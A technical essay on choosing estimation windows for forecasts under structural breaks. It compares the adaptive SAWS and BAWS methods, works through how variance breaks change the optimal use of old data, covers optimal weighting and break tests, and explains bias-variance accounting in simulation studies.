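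Eklund and colleagues monitor for a break as the data arrive. They add up the one-step forecast errors, divide the sum by an estimate of the noise, and signal a break when the result crosses a boundary. They treat the date of the signal as the date of the break, wait a few dates, and then gradually move from the full-window forecast to one based on later data. Monitoring was never worse than the full window in their single-break experiments, but it gained little. When the intercept rose from 0 to 0.8, monitoring reduced the root mean squared forecast error by 1%, compared with 12% for a 20-observation rolling window.

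A rise in variance can trigger false alarms in such a method. Eklund and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from an initial period without breaks. If the standard deviation later doubles, the scaled sum of errors varies twice as much as the boundary allows for, and a 5% probability of crossing the boundary by chance at a given date rises to about a third. Pesaran and Pick's test is less prone to this problem because it allows the variance to differ between segments.

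### How SAWS and BAWS choose a window

The two adaptive methods share one procedure, which they repeat at every date:

1. For each candidate length k, calculate the forecast from the last k observations. This is their average if the target is the mean, or their sample quantile if the target is a quantile.
2. For each shorter candidate i, calculate the average loss of both forecasts on the last i observations. Subtract the loss of the i-forecast from that of the k-forecast.
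3. Reject k if this excess loss is above the threshold for i, for any i.
4. Forecast with the longest window that survives.

The excess loss is never negative, because the i-forecast is the best possible fit to its own data. With squared loss, it is the squared difference between the two averages. In A1, ten dates after the jump, if the averages equal their expected values, the last 10 observations average 2 and the last 250 average 1.04, so the excess loss is 0.96² = 0.92. This exceeds both the SAWS threshold for i = 10, which is about 0.21, and the BAWS threshold, which is about 0.07, so both methods reject the 250-observation window.

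SAWS takes its threshold from a formula. With one observation per date and a single number to estimate, Huang and Wang use

C × log(1/a + 1 + t) / i for the mean,

C × √(log(1/a + 1 + t) / i) for a quantile,

where t is the date and C and a are constants. Li and colleagues set a to 0.1 in both cases, and C to 0.3 for the mean and 0.5 for the quantile. The threshold falls as i grows because longer windows give more precise averages, but it contains no estimate of how noisy the data are.

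BAWS replaces the formula with a bootstrap. It draws i values at random, with replacement, from the last i observations and calculates a new forecast from them. It then calculates the excess loss, which is how much worse this forecast fits the original i observations than the forecast that fits them best. BAWS repeats this 500 times and sets the threshold to the β-quantile of the excess losses, with β = 0.90 by default. For serially dependent data, it resamples blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the dependence.

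### Noise and the threshold

For the mean, the bootstrap threshold at β = 0.90 is about 2.7 times the variance of the data, divided by i, so it quadruples when the standard deviation doubles. The next table compares the two thresholds at date 1,000 for a reference window of 25 observations. The last two columns give the probability that this one comparison rejects a much longer window when the mean has not changed.

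| Standard deviation | SAWS threshold | BAWS threshold | False rejection, SAWS | False rejection, BAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.053 | 4% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 15% | 10% |

Suppose the last 25 observations average 1.32 and a long window averages 1.00. The excess loss is 0.32² = 0.102, so SAWS rejects the long window regardless of the noise level. BAWS also rejects it if the standard deviation is 0.5, because a gap this large would then be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the standard deviation is 1, the gap is only 1.6 times the size typical of chance variation, so BAWS keeps the long window.

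The published variances fit this explanation. A2 and A3 have the same means, but the average variance of the data over the forecast dates is 2.6 times as large in A3. From A2 to A3, the variance of the forecasts of the mean also grows by a factor of 2.6 for BAWS, from 0.0086 to 0.0227, but by a factor of 22 for SAWS, from 0.0088 to 0.194. A larger C would reduce false rejections when the data are noisy but make SAWS slower to react to breaks when the noise is low. Huang and Wang acknowledge that their thresholds rely on knowing the noise level and suggest adaptive thresholds as future work.

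The preset threshold does not adjust to the scale of the losses, so its effect also depends on their unit of measurement. In the GARCH setting, Li and colleagues record daily losses as fractions, so a loss of 1% is 0.01. With C = 0.5 and a reference window of 250, SAWS can reject a longer window only if the two VaR forecasts differ by at least 0.09, or nine percentage points of daily loss. This will almost never happen, even after the rise in volatility, so SAWS behaves much like the full window. If the losses were in per cent, the same constant would require a difference of only 0.09 percentage points. BAWS would make the same choices with either unit.

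The methods also differ in what happens after a false rejection. The faster version of SAWS, which Huang and Wang use in their experiments, permanently discards all data older than the chosen window, so the window can then grow by only one observation per date. If a false rejection cuts the window to 8 observations, the extra CR over the next 100 dates is about 0.6 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 2.5 when it is 1. BAWS keeps longer windows among its candidates and can return to one at the next date. A direct comparison of SAWS and BAWS may therefore mix the effect of the threshold with that of the candidate windows. Running both thresholds on the same candidates would separate the two effects.

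### The threshold level as a tuning choice

BAWS still requires choosing a constant, β. At β = 0.90, a single comparison falsely rejects a good window about 10% of the time, but each long window is compared with many shorter ones. In Li and colleagues' example grid of lengths, a window of 500 is compared with about 28 shorter windows. These comparisons overlap heavily, so the overall rate of false rejection is hard to calculate, but it must be well above 10%. Li and colleagues describe a correction for multiple comparisons, but consider it too conservative and adjust β instead.

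Their results for A1 show how much this choice matters:

| β | Average window, mean | Variance, mean | CR, mean | Average window, VaR | Variance, VaR | CR, VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 263 | 0.0130 | 24.9 | 442 | 0.0084 | 4.7 |
| 0.85 | 323 | 0.0106 | 21.6 | 505 | 0.0069 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 390 | 0.0079 | 17.9 | 573 | 0.0055 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 468 | 0.0051 | 14.3 | 645 | 0.0042 | 5.6 |
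| 0.99 | 547 | 0.0027 | 11.9 | 732 | 0.0030 | 7.3 |

Raising β from 0.80 to 0.99 halves BAWS's CR for the mean and increases it by about half for VaR. For the mean, SAWS has a CR of 14.8, which is lower than that of BAWS at the default β of 0.90 but higher at 0.95. For VaR, BAWS has a lower CR than SAWS (20.4) at every β.

The window lengths may explain why the two targets need different levels of β. A window that always reached back exactly to the last break would have an average length of 583 over the forecast dates. For the mean, BAWS chooses shorter windows than this at every level, so raising β brings them closer to the ideal. For VaR, the average length is already 573 when β is 0.90, and higher levels make BAWS keep more data from before the break. The mean absolute bias for VaR rises from 0.060 when β is 0.90 to 0.093 when it is 0.99.

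Li and colleagues describe BAWS as stable across these levels and 0.90 as a balanced choice. In A1, 0.90 is not the best level for either target, so there is no sign that they tuned it to this setting. But "stable" is generous for the mean, and the CR is still falling at the highest level they tried.

High values of β do well for the mean in A1 partly because the jump is large. With a jump of two standard deviations, about two new observations push the expected gap past the threshold, even at β = 0.99. If the mean moved only from 1 to 1.1, this would take about 68 observations at β = 0.90 and 166 at β = 0.99. Choosing β on A1 would therefore tune it to large breaks.

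### Separate tuning series and equal effort

To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the constants on one set of series and test the methods on another. The two sets need at least separate random draws, and preferably different break dates and jump sizes too, so that the constants are not chosen using information about the test.

Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. For instance, the experimenter could try five values each of β, C, γ and the rolling window length, choose the best value of each by the same measure, and then fix it. The constants may need to differ between the mean and VaR. If the experimenter tunes one method separately for the two, they should do the same for every method.

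The rolling window's CR depends heavily on the window's length. In A1, its CR for the mean is roughly 375/k + k/3 for a window of length k, where 375/k is the variance summed over 1,500 dates and k/3 is the squared bias summed after the jump. For the usual 250 observations, the formula gives about 85, close to the published 85.6. The best length is about 34, which gives a CR of about 23, not far from the 17.9 of BAWS.

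A fair test would then use this tuned window on other data. In A2, which has one jump of the same size and another twice as large, the CR is about 70 for the window of 34, 41.7 for BAWS and 420 for the conventional 250-observation window. BAWS therefore still has an advantage over a fixed window, but the factor is 1.7 when the window is tuned, compared with 10 for the conventional window. A window of 34 would be a bad choice for the 95% quantile, which is one reason to tune separately for each target.

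SAWS was treated unequally in the published comparisons. For the simulations, Li and colleagues took its constants from Huang and Wang's experiments. Huang and Wang had used 0.3 and 0.5 for problems with ten unknown parameters and a noise standard deviation of 1. They used C = 10 for electricity demand and C = 5 for nurse staffing, so they did not treat any value as universal.

For the S&P 500 data, Li and colleagues set SAWS's constant C to 0.05, which gave the lowest average loss over the whole period among the seven values they report. At C = 0.5, SAWS had the same average loss as the full window. Even though SAWS used the best of the seven values on the test data, BAWS had a slightly lower loss over the whole period, 2.26 against 2.31. This is better evidence for BAWS than a win over an untuned SAWS would be.

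### When a method's authors design its test

Authors who propose a method usually also choose the test series, the competitors and the tuning. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) warns that they may leave out the best competitors, consciously or not, and calls for studies by researchers with no stake in any of the methods.

There is some evidence that this affects published results. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) describes a survey of articles in seven computational science journals. Papers that proposed a new method very often named it the winner and were never negative about it. This could partly be because journals are reluctant to publish new methods that lose. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) cites more direct evidence from a survey of methods for processing molecular data. The papers that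 introduced a method were more optimistic about it than later, more neutral papers. Neither survey covers forecasting, but forecasting papers probably have the same problem.

Both adaptive methods have so far been tested mainly by their own authors. In Huang and Wang's simulations, SAWS beat every fixed window, and in Li and colleagues' simulations, BAWS beat SAWS for VaR in every setting. To their credit, Li and colleagues also report the settings in which BAWS loses to SAWS for the mean. But they do not include exponential weighting, window averaging or break detection, so their simulations cannot show whether BAWS beats these simpler alternatives.

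One partial remedy is to compare only the competitors in such a paper with each other, since its authors have less reason to favour any of them. The *Plea* suggests this, but cautions that the competitors have probably received less attention than they would in a neutral study. For example, Li and colleagues compared SAWS with fixed windows in their simulations, but ran SAWS with borrowed constants.

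*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that a method's evaluation in the article that introduces it should be considered provisional, partly because of bias and partly because nobody yet knows enough about a new method to plan a decisive test of it. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (2022) recommends caution about new methods that perform best in their inventors' simulations, and recommends that later studies test methods on a wider range of problems.

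A useful next step would be for a neutral team to run BAWS on Huang and Wang's simulated series and a retuned SAWS on A1 to A3, with the same candidate windows for both methods.

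## How a variance break changes the best amount of past data

Data from before a small, recent jump can improve a forecast of the mean, even when the forecaster knows the date of the jump. The best number of earlier observations to keep also depends on the variance on each side of the break.

### The error of an average that spans a break

Suppose a window contains a old observations, from before the break, and b new ones, from after it. All are independent, and the forecast is their average. Its errors are:

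bias = a/(a + b) × (μ_old − μ_new)

variance = (a × σ_old² + b × σ_new²) / (a + b)²

mean squared error (MSE) = bias² + variance.

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which compares the forecast with the outcome, is larger than the MSE by σ_new², whatever the window.

Take b = 25 and a jump of 0.3 in the mean, and consider adding 25 old observations:

| | Variance rises from 0.25 to 1 | Variance falls from 1 to 0.25 |
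|---|---|---|
| MSE, 25 new observations only | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Squared bias with 25 old observations added | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Variance with 25 old observations added | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| MSE with 25 old observations added | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The average of all 50 observations is equally accurate whether the variance has risen or fallen, because half of the data have each variance. But the average of the new observations alone is four times as accurate when the variance has fallen as when it has risen. Including the 25 old observations therefore reduces the error when the variance has risen and more than triples it when the variance has fallen.

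Writing d for the jump in the mean, the number of old observations that minimises the MSE is

a = b × (2σ_new² − σ_old²) / (2b × d² − σ_old²),

provided that the numerator and denominator are both positive. When the variance rises, this gives about 10 old observations and an MSE of 0.030. Adding more than 35 would be worse than adding none. When the variance falls, the numerator is negative and every old observation increases the error.

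A simpler condition shows whether the first old observation is worth adding. It reduces the MSE if

d² + σ_old² < (2 + 1/b) × σ_new².

The left side is the expected squared distance between an old observation and the new mean. The old observation does harm only if this value exceeds a limit of about twice the variance of a new observation. In the example, the value is 0.34 and the limit is 2.04 when the variance rises, so the old observation does no harm. When the variance falls, the value is 1.09 and the limit is 0.51, so it does.

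If the mean does not change, old data cause no bias, and after a rise in variance every old observation lowers the MSE. After a fall in variance, adding a few old observations raises the MSE, but adding enough of them lowers it. With 25 new observations and a variance that has fallen from 1 to 0.25, adding 12 old observations raises the MSE from 0.010 to 0.013. Adding 50 brings it back to 0.010, and adding 75 lowers it to 0.008.

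Under these formulas, the jumps in settings A1 to A3 are so large that, once a new observation has arrived, the best window never includes more than one observation from before the latest break. These settings can therefore test whether a method discards stale data, but not whether it keeps older data that are still useful. A setting that combines a jump of 0.3 with a rise in variance would test this.

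### The general result for regressions

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006; journal version 2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a similar result for regressions with several predictors. They write the MSFE as σ_new² × (1 + B + E), where σ_new² is the noise variance after the break, and B and E are the squared bias and the estimation variance, each divided by σ_new². Starting the window earlier never reduces B. It never increases E if the old noise variance is no larger than the new one, but otherwise E can rise or fall.

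The best share of old data is therefore larger when the coefficients change little, when the variance rises at the break, and when few observations have arrived since then. In the example with rising variance, the best number of old observations stays close to 10 as new data arrive, but their share of the window falls from 29% after 25 new observations to 9% after 100.

The proof assumes a single break at a known date, no further break in the forecast period, and shocks that are uncorrelated over time. It also assumes that the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning independent of the shocks at all dates. An average satisfies this condition because its only predictor is a constant, but a regression on the series's own previous value does not, because that value contains the previous shock. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that the assumption often fails in practice, and they use simulation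 for such cases. For models whose predictors have to be estimated from a larger set of series, Djogbenou adds another term to the forecast error, which also depends on the window.

A window that is best for estimating the coefficients can be too long for estimating the variance. Pesaran and Timmermann note that after a rise in variance alone, the forecaster should estimate the coefficients from all the data but calculate the uncertainty of the forecast from the new variance. The same idea could help with Value-at-Risk. For normal data, the 95% quantile is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and the two can be estimated from different windows. Suppose there are 75 old observations with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 25 new ones with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating both the mean and the standard deviation from the new data gives a typical error of about 0.31 for the quantile. Estimating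 the mean from all 100 observations and only the standard deviation from the new ones reduces the error to about 0.24. This assumes that the data are normal and that the mean has not changed.

### Simulations with a break only in volatility

Pesaran and Timmermann simulate two variables, y and x. The variable y depends on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on the previous value of x, with a coefficient of 1. The variable x depends only on its own previous value, also with a coefficient of 0.9. The samples contain 100 or 200 observations, with a break after a quarter, half or three quarters of them. Every method makes one forecast of y at the end of the sample, and each experiment has 5,000 replications.

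Of the eight experiments with at most one break, numbers 7 and 8 change only the volatility of y. The standard deviation of its shocks rises from 1 to 4 in experiment 7 and falls from 1 to 0.5 in experiment 8. Experiment 1 has no break, and the other five change one or both coefficients in the equation for y. These breaks leave the long-run mean unchanged, unlike the jumps in level considered so far.

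For samples of 100, the table shows the MSFE from using only post-break data divided by the MSFE from using the full window. Values above 1 mean that the full window has the lower MSFE.

| Change at the break | After 25, known date | After 25, estimated | After 50, known date | After 50, estimated | After 75, known date | After 75, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of y, 1 to 4 (experiment 7) | 1.019 | 1.036 | 1.060 | 1.104 | 1.174 | 1.207 |
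| Volatility of y, 1 to 0.5 (experiment 8) | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.030 | 1.006 | 1.136 | 1.008 |
| Coefficient on x, 1 to 1.5 (experiment 4) | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.863 |
| Coefficient on x, 1 to 2 (experiment 5) | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.369 | 0.400 |

When a break occurs after observation 75, discarding the earlier data raises the MSFE by 17% if volatility rises and by 14% if it falls, even though the forecaster knows the break date. If the coefficient on x doubles instead, discarding the earlier data reduces the MSFE by 63%.

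As in Hännikäinen's experiments, the full window does well when only the variance changes, because the old data add almost no bias. With a break after observation 75, including them quadruples the sample. In experiment 7 they are also much less noisy than the new data. In experiment 8 they are noisier, but there are three times as many of them.

The formula for an average gives the same ranking but much smaller differences. With 75 old and 25 new observations, discarding the old ones raises the MSFE by 3.7% when the standard deviation rises from 1 to 4, and by 0.7% when it falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect is probably larger for the regression because it has several coefficients to estimate and its predictors change slowly, so 25 consecutive values contain little independent information.

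When volatility falls after only 25 observations, the ratio from the formula for an average is 0.996, slightly in favour of the new data, while the simulated ratio is 1.004. By a rough calculation, the random error with 5,000 replications is about 0.005, too large to tell from the simulation which window is better.

### When the forecaster has to estimate the break date

When the break date is unknown, Pesaran and Timmermann estimate it with the Bai–Perron method, a standard search for changes in regression coefficients. If they find no break, they use the full window as the "post-break" window.

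Not knowing the break date has opposite effects in the two volatility experiments. When volatility falls after observation 75, the relative MSFE improves from 1.136 to 1.008. The coefficients have not changed, so the search usually finds no break and the forecaster keeps all the data, which is the better choice. When volatility rises, the relative MSFE worsens from 1.174 to 1.207.

Pesaran and Timmermann attribute the poor results in these experiments to missed breaks. But a search that misses the break uses the full window, which gives a ratio of 1, so false detection is a more likely cause of the 1.207. In a short and very noisy final stretch, separate coefficients can appear to fit much better by chance. The window lengths support this explanation. One method that relies on the estimated date uses 82 observations on average in experiment 7, compared with 98 in both experiment 8 and the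 experiment without a break. A false break near the end can also leave fewer observations than restarting at the true date would. The problem remains when the sample is doubled to 200 observations with a break after 150, where the ratio is 1.089 with a known date and 1.192 with an estimated one.

Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, point to the same danger. Tests that allow for changing variance only through robust standard errors find coefficient breaks too often in small samples, and every false break shortens the estimation window. Their alternative has two steps:

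1. Test for a break in the coefficients, and then test whether the typical size of the remaining errors changes at some date.
2. If it does, divide the data by the estimated standard deviation in each period and test the coefficients again.

The variance and the coefficients can change at different dates. In simulations that extend Pesaran and Timmermann's design, rescaling is most useful when there is no coefficient break, or when the variance changes at the same time as the coefficients or later. If the variance changes later, the data after the coefficient break have two noise levels, so rescaling improves the estimates from that window. If the variance changes first, all the data in that window have the same variance, and rescaling does not affect the estimates.

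The trade-off between bias and variance is hard to exploit even when the break date is known. One of Pesaran and Timmermann's methods estimates the size of the break and calculates the best window from it. In experiments 7 and 8, with a break after observation 75, it should keep all 100 observations. It keeps 65 and 62 on average, because chance differences between the old and new estimates look like a coefficient break. Its relative MSFE is 1.136 and 1.123, only slightly better than discarding all the old data.

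Cross-validation, which picks the window that forecast best over the last 25 observations, loses only 3.0% and 2.4% in these experiments. But when the coefficient on x doubles, its ratio is 0.559, compared with 0.369 for the post-break window. This is partly due to the design. The method reserves 25 observations for evaluation and at least 10 for estimation, so its shortest window has about 36 observations, 11 of them from before the break, and it cannot choose the window that would have been best.

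### Weighting old data instead of discarding them

A window gives each old observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the weights that minimise the MSFE. For an average with one break, all the old observations share one weight and all the new ones share another. The ratio of the new weight to the old is

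(σ_old² + a × d²) / σ_new²

and the resulting error is

MSE = 1 / [b/σ_new² + 1/(d² + σ_old²/a)].

This is the usual rule for combining two independent estimates. The old average has an expected squared error of d² + σ_old²/a as a forecast of the new mean, the new average has one of σ_new²/b, and each receives a weight in inverse proportion to its error. In the example with 25 old and 25 new observations:

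| | Variance rises from 0.25 to 1 | Variance falls from 1 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, new observations only | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| MSE, equal weights | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| MSE, optimal weights | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| Share of weight on old data | 29% | 7% |

With the right weights, old data help a little even when the variance has fallen. Their value is limited because no amount of old data removes the jump in the mean. If that jump is d = 0.3, an unlimited supply of old observations is worth about 11 new ones when the new variance is 1, and fewer than 3 when it is 0.25.

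If only the variance changes, the optimal weight on a new observation relative to an old one is σ_old²/σ_new². After a rise in variance, an old observation should get more weight than a new one, but exponential down-weighting gives it less. Optimal weights can still reduce the forecast error very little, because that error includes the noise in the next value. If the variance of the data rises from 1 to 16 after 75 of 100 observations, optimal weights reduce the MSFE of an average by only 0.2% compared with equal weights. If it falls from 1 to 0.25, the reduction is 0.9%.

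Optimal weights depend on the size of the jump, which the forecaster can't calculate without knowing the new mean. Pesaran and colleagues show that with several breaks, the oldest regime may get the most weight, because its bias offsets the bias from another regime, and that some weights can be negative. In setting A2, where the mean goes from 1 to 0 to 2, twice the average of the first regime minus the average of the second is an unbiased forecast for the third. A benchmark with optimal weights could therefore forecast the last jump almost perfectly before seeing any data from the new regime. Such a benchmark would be misleading, because its accuracy would be an accident of the chosen means.

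When the break date is unknown, Pesaran and colleagues average the optimal weights over all possible break dates. The resulting "robust" weights rise smoothly towards the present. In large samples, they do not depend on the change in variance if the mean also changes. If there is no break, they double the forecast variance relative to equal weights, which raises the MSFE by about 1% with 100 observations.

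Their simulations, with 10,000 replications, show how much the missing information matters. The next table gives the MSFE relative to equal weights when the mean jumps five observations before the end of a sample of 100 and the variance stays constant:

| Method | Jump of 0.5 standard deviations | Jump of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, true date and size | 0.893 | 0.256 |
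| Optimal weights, estimated date and size | 1.022 | 0.320 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.039 | 0.319 |
| Robust weights, any break date | 0.953 | 0.775 |
| Robust weights, break in the last quarter | 0.912 | 0.473 |

For the small jump, estimating the break is worse than ignoring it, and the robust weights do best among the methods that don't require knowing the true break. For the large jump, estimating the break is far better than ignoring it. The method in the last row assumes that the break is in the final quarter of the sample, which is always true in this design. Forecasters with real data would rarely know this so reliably, so that row needs some caution. Pesaran and colleagues report qualitatively similar results from experiments with a break in the variance.

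### Testing whether a break is worth modelling

An ordinary break test asks whether the coefficients changed at all. For forecasting, it is more useful to know whether they changed enough to justify discarding data. Comparing the MSE of the full window with that of the new observations alone shows that the full window is better when

d² < σ_new²/b + (2σ_new² − σ_old²)/a.

If the variance is constant, the right side is σ² × (1/a + 1/b), the squared standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. A known break is then worth modelling only if the jump exceeds one standard error. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive this threshold for regressions and base a test on it. When the break date is known, the test rejects at the 5% level if their statistic exceeds 7.00, instead of the conventional 3.84.

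A change in variance affects how large a jump in the mean must be before discarding the old data improves the forecast. In the example with 25 observations on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 whether the variance rises from 0.25 to 1 or falls from 1 to 0.25. After the rise, the full window is better for any jump up to 0.33. After the fall, it is worse even if there is no jump. A threshold of one standard error for discarding old data is therefore too low after the rise and too high after the fall.

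Estimating the break date raises the threshold. Boot and Pick calculate that the jump must be about 3.0 standard errors if the break comes 15% of the way through the sample, and 1.2 if it comes at 85%. An error in the date can make the window too short or too long. A late break leaves a short new sample, so a slightly long window can help and the exact date matters less.

They apply the test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using ten-year estimation windows and looking for breaks in the intercept. With one lag in the forecasting model, a standard test finds a break in 22% of the windows and their test finds one in 10%. With six lags, the figures are 11% and 4%. Choosing between the full and post-break windows with their test instead of the standard one reduces the MSFE by an average of 5% with one lag and 7% with six. These averages leave out forecasts for which no test found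 a break, so the gain over all forecasts is smaller.

Boot and Pick show that the optimal-weights forecast is a mixture of the full-window and post-break forecasts. If ζ is the square of the jump measured in standard errors, the full-window forecast receives a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), which is one half at the threshold for a known break date. The mixture beats the post-break forecast for almost every break size and date, but when the date is estimated, it beats the full-window forecast only if the break is fairly large. Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022), in *Optimal forecast under structural breaks*, also combine the full-sample and post-break estimates.

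The same comparison helps to judge the adaptive windows. Li and colleagues illustrate BAWS with 250 old and 250 new observations, where the method can use either the new data or all 500. The excess loss of the longer window is a quarter of the squared gap between the old and new averages. At the default β of 0.90, BAWS keeps the longer window if this gap is less than about 0.21 new standard deviations:

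| Standard deviation | Largest jump for which old data reduce the MSE | Largest observed gap that BAWS accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 | None | 0.10 |

With constant variance, the BAWS limit is 2.3 standard errors, not far from the 1.95 that Boot and Pick find for a break in the middle of the sample at an unknown date, so some of its tolerance is reasonable. But the limit depends only on the noise in the recent data, so after a fall in variance BAWS applies the same limit as if the old data had been equally precise. If the mean also jumps by 0.1, keeping the old data raises the MSE from 0.0010 to 0.0038, and the BAWS comparison would keep them about half the time.

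## Averaging bias, variance and squared error over time

After a break, the bias and variance of a forecast change from date to date. Setting A1, where the mean jumps once from 1 to 2, has 1,500 forecast dates, but a results table usually gives one bias, one variance and one mean squared error for all of them. How these figures relate depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after squaring or taking absolute values.

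### The formulas

Let f_{t,l} be the forecast for date t in replication l, f̄_t the average of the N forecasts for that date, and θ_t the target. At each date,

bias: B_t = f̄_t − θ_t

variance: V_t = Σ_l (f_{t,l} − f̄_t)² / (N − 1)

squared error: M_t = Σ_l (f_{t,l} − θ_t)² / N.

Li and colleagues then average |B_t|, V_t and M_t over the forecast dates to get the mean absolute bias (MAB), the average variance and the mean squared error (MSE), respectively.

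At any single date, squared bias and variance add up to the squared error. To see why, split each error into two parts:

f_{t,l} − θ_t = (f_{t,l} − f̄_t) + B_t.

The square of the right side is (f_{t,l} − f̄_t)² + 2B_t(f_{t,l} − f̄_t) + B_t². Over the replications, the middle term averages to zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

M_t = B_t² + V_t × (N − 1)/N.

With 1,000 replications the last factor is 0.999, so it hardly matters.

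Over all dates, the MSE is therefore the average squared bias plus the average variance. But MAB is an average of absolute biases, and its square is smaller than the average squared bias unless the bias has the same size at every date. Ignoring the factor (N − 1)/N, the relation is

MSE = MAB² + variance of |B_t| across dates + average variance.

A forecast with a bias of 0.1 at every date has the same MAB as one with a bias of 1 at every tenth date and no bias at the others, but their average squared biases are 0.01 and 0.1. Breaks concentrate bias in short stretches, so the middle term can easily be the largest. Readers can get the average squared bias from a published table by subtracting the average variance from the MSE.

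### The rolling window by hand

The 250-observation rolling window in A1 is simple enough to work out exactly. Its bias is −1 for date 1,001 and shrinks by 1/250 at each later date until it reaches zero at date 1,251. The absolute biases sum to

(250 + 249 + … + 1) / 250 = 125.5,

which gives an MAB of 125.5/1,500 = 0.0837. The squared biases sum to

(250² + 249² + … + 1²) / 250² = 83.8.

The variance is 0.25/250 = 0.001 at every date, or 1.5 in total. The summed squared error is then 85.3, and the MSE is 0.0569.

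MAB squared plus the average variance is 0.0070 + 0.0010 = 0.0080, about a seventh of the MSE. The remaining 0.0489 arises because the size of the bias varies across dates. The bias is zero on 1,250 dates and averages 0.5 in absolute value on the other 250.

The same sums work for other windows and settings. For forecasts of the mean, Li and colleagues publish the summed squared error instead of the MSE, so the table uses sums:

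| Setting and window | MAB by hand | MAB published | Squared bias, summed | Variance, summed | Total by hand | Total published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 250 | 0.0837 | 0.0845 | 83.8 | 1.50 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| A1, 500 | 0.1670 | 0.1678 | 167.2 | 0.75 | 167.9 | 168.4 |
| A1, full | 0.4623 | 0.4631 | 500.4 | 0.35 | 500.7 | 501.9 |
| A2, 250 | 0.2510 | 0.2514 | 419.2 | 1.50 | 420.7 | 420.5 |
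| A3, 250 | 0.2510 | 0.2516 | 419.2 | 3.76 | 422.9 | 422.9 |

Doubling the size of a jump doubles the absolute biases and quadruples the squared biases. The second break in A2 and A3, where the mean rises from 0 to 2, therefore causes 80% of the summed squared bias.

This agreement makes the rolling window a good test of simulation code before the code is used on an adaptive method whose correct results are unknown. If a programming mistake lets the window include the outcome being forecast, the date with a bias of −1 disappears and the total for A1 falls by 1. With 1,000 replications, the random error in that total is only about 0.2, so the mistake would be visible. Another easy mistake is to enter the variance, 0.25, where the software requires a standard deviation. MAB would stay close to 0.084, but the average variance would be 0.00025 instead of 0.0010.

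### Absolute values and few replications

The published MABs are all slightly higher than the calculated ones, partly because f̄_t is itself an estimate. Even when a method is unbiased at some date, the average of its N forecasts misses the target by a small amount, and taking the absolute value makes every miss positive. The expected size of the miss is about 0.8 × √(V_t/N).

For the 250-observation window and 1,000 replications, this is 0.0008 on each of the 1,250 unbiased dates, which adds 0.0007 to MAB and accounts for most of the difference between 0.0837 and 0.0845. MAB would be about 0.086 with 100 replications and about 0.090 with 10.

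The effect is larger for methods whose forecasts vary more, so it can distort a comparison. In A3, SAWS has an average variance of 0.194 for the mean, so sampling error alone could produce an MAB of up to 0.011, compared with the published 0.0133. For BAWS, sampling error could account for at most 0.004 of the published 0.0216.

Subtracting the average variance from the MSE avoids this problem, because the squared sampling errors cancel on average. In A3 it gives an average squared bias of 0.004 for SAWS and 0.020 for BAWS. The two dates immediately after the breaks, when no method has data with the new mean yet, contribute 0.0033 to each figure. So SAWS reacts to these breaks almost as fast as possible, and nearly all of its error in this setting is variance.

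### What the experimenter holds fixed

The split between bias and variance also depends on what changes from one replication to the next. Suppose a forecaster is still using the old mean just after a jump. If the mean jumps by +1 in every replication, every error is −1, so the bias is −1, the variance of the errors is 0 and the MSE is 1. If the same forecaster faces a jump of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the errors cancel on average, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 1, but the MSE is still 1.

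In this second case, the variance is that of the errors. The forecasts do not vary, because the forecaster always issues the old mean. When targets differ between replications, the experimenter has to subtract each replication's target from its forecast and compute both bias and variance from the resulting errors. Otherwise the squared bias and the variance do not add up to the MSE.

Random break dates have a similar but weaker effect. The next table shows the 250-observation window in three versions of A1:

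| Break in each replication | MAB | Squared bias, summed | Variance of errors, summed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1,001, always upwards | 0.084 | 84 | 1.5 | 85 |
| Random date from 800 to 1,200, always upwards | 0.084 | 33 | 53 | 85 |
| Date 1,001, upwards or downwards at random | 0 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

With random break dates, the average error at any date mixes replications that have just had their break with others that have recovered or not yet had one. This spreads the bias over more dates without changing its sum, so MAB stays the same. The squared bias falls, and the variance rises by the same amount.

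The general rule behind the table is the law of total variance, which *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) describes as splitting the variance of a quantity into a part that a second variable explains and a part that it leaves unexplained. If the second variable is the pattern of breaks, the unexplained part is ordinary sampling noise and the explained part is variation in bias between patterns. Studies of machine-learning models also have to choose what to condition on. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that holding the inputs fixed tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance than drawing them anew. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) points out that it is unclear which source of randomness to condition on, and proposes a decomposition that treats all sources alike. In a forecasting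 comparison, conditioning on the breaks is the more natural choice, since the experimenter wants to know how a method responds to them.

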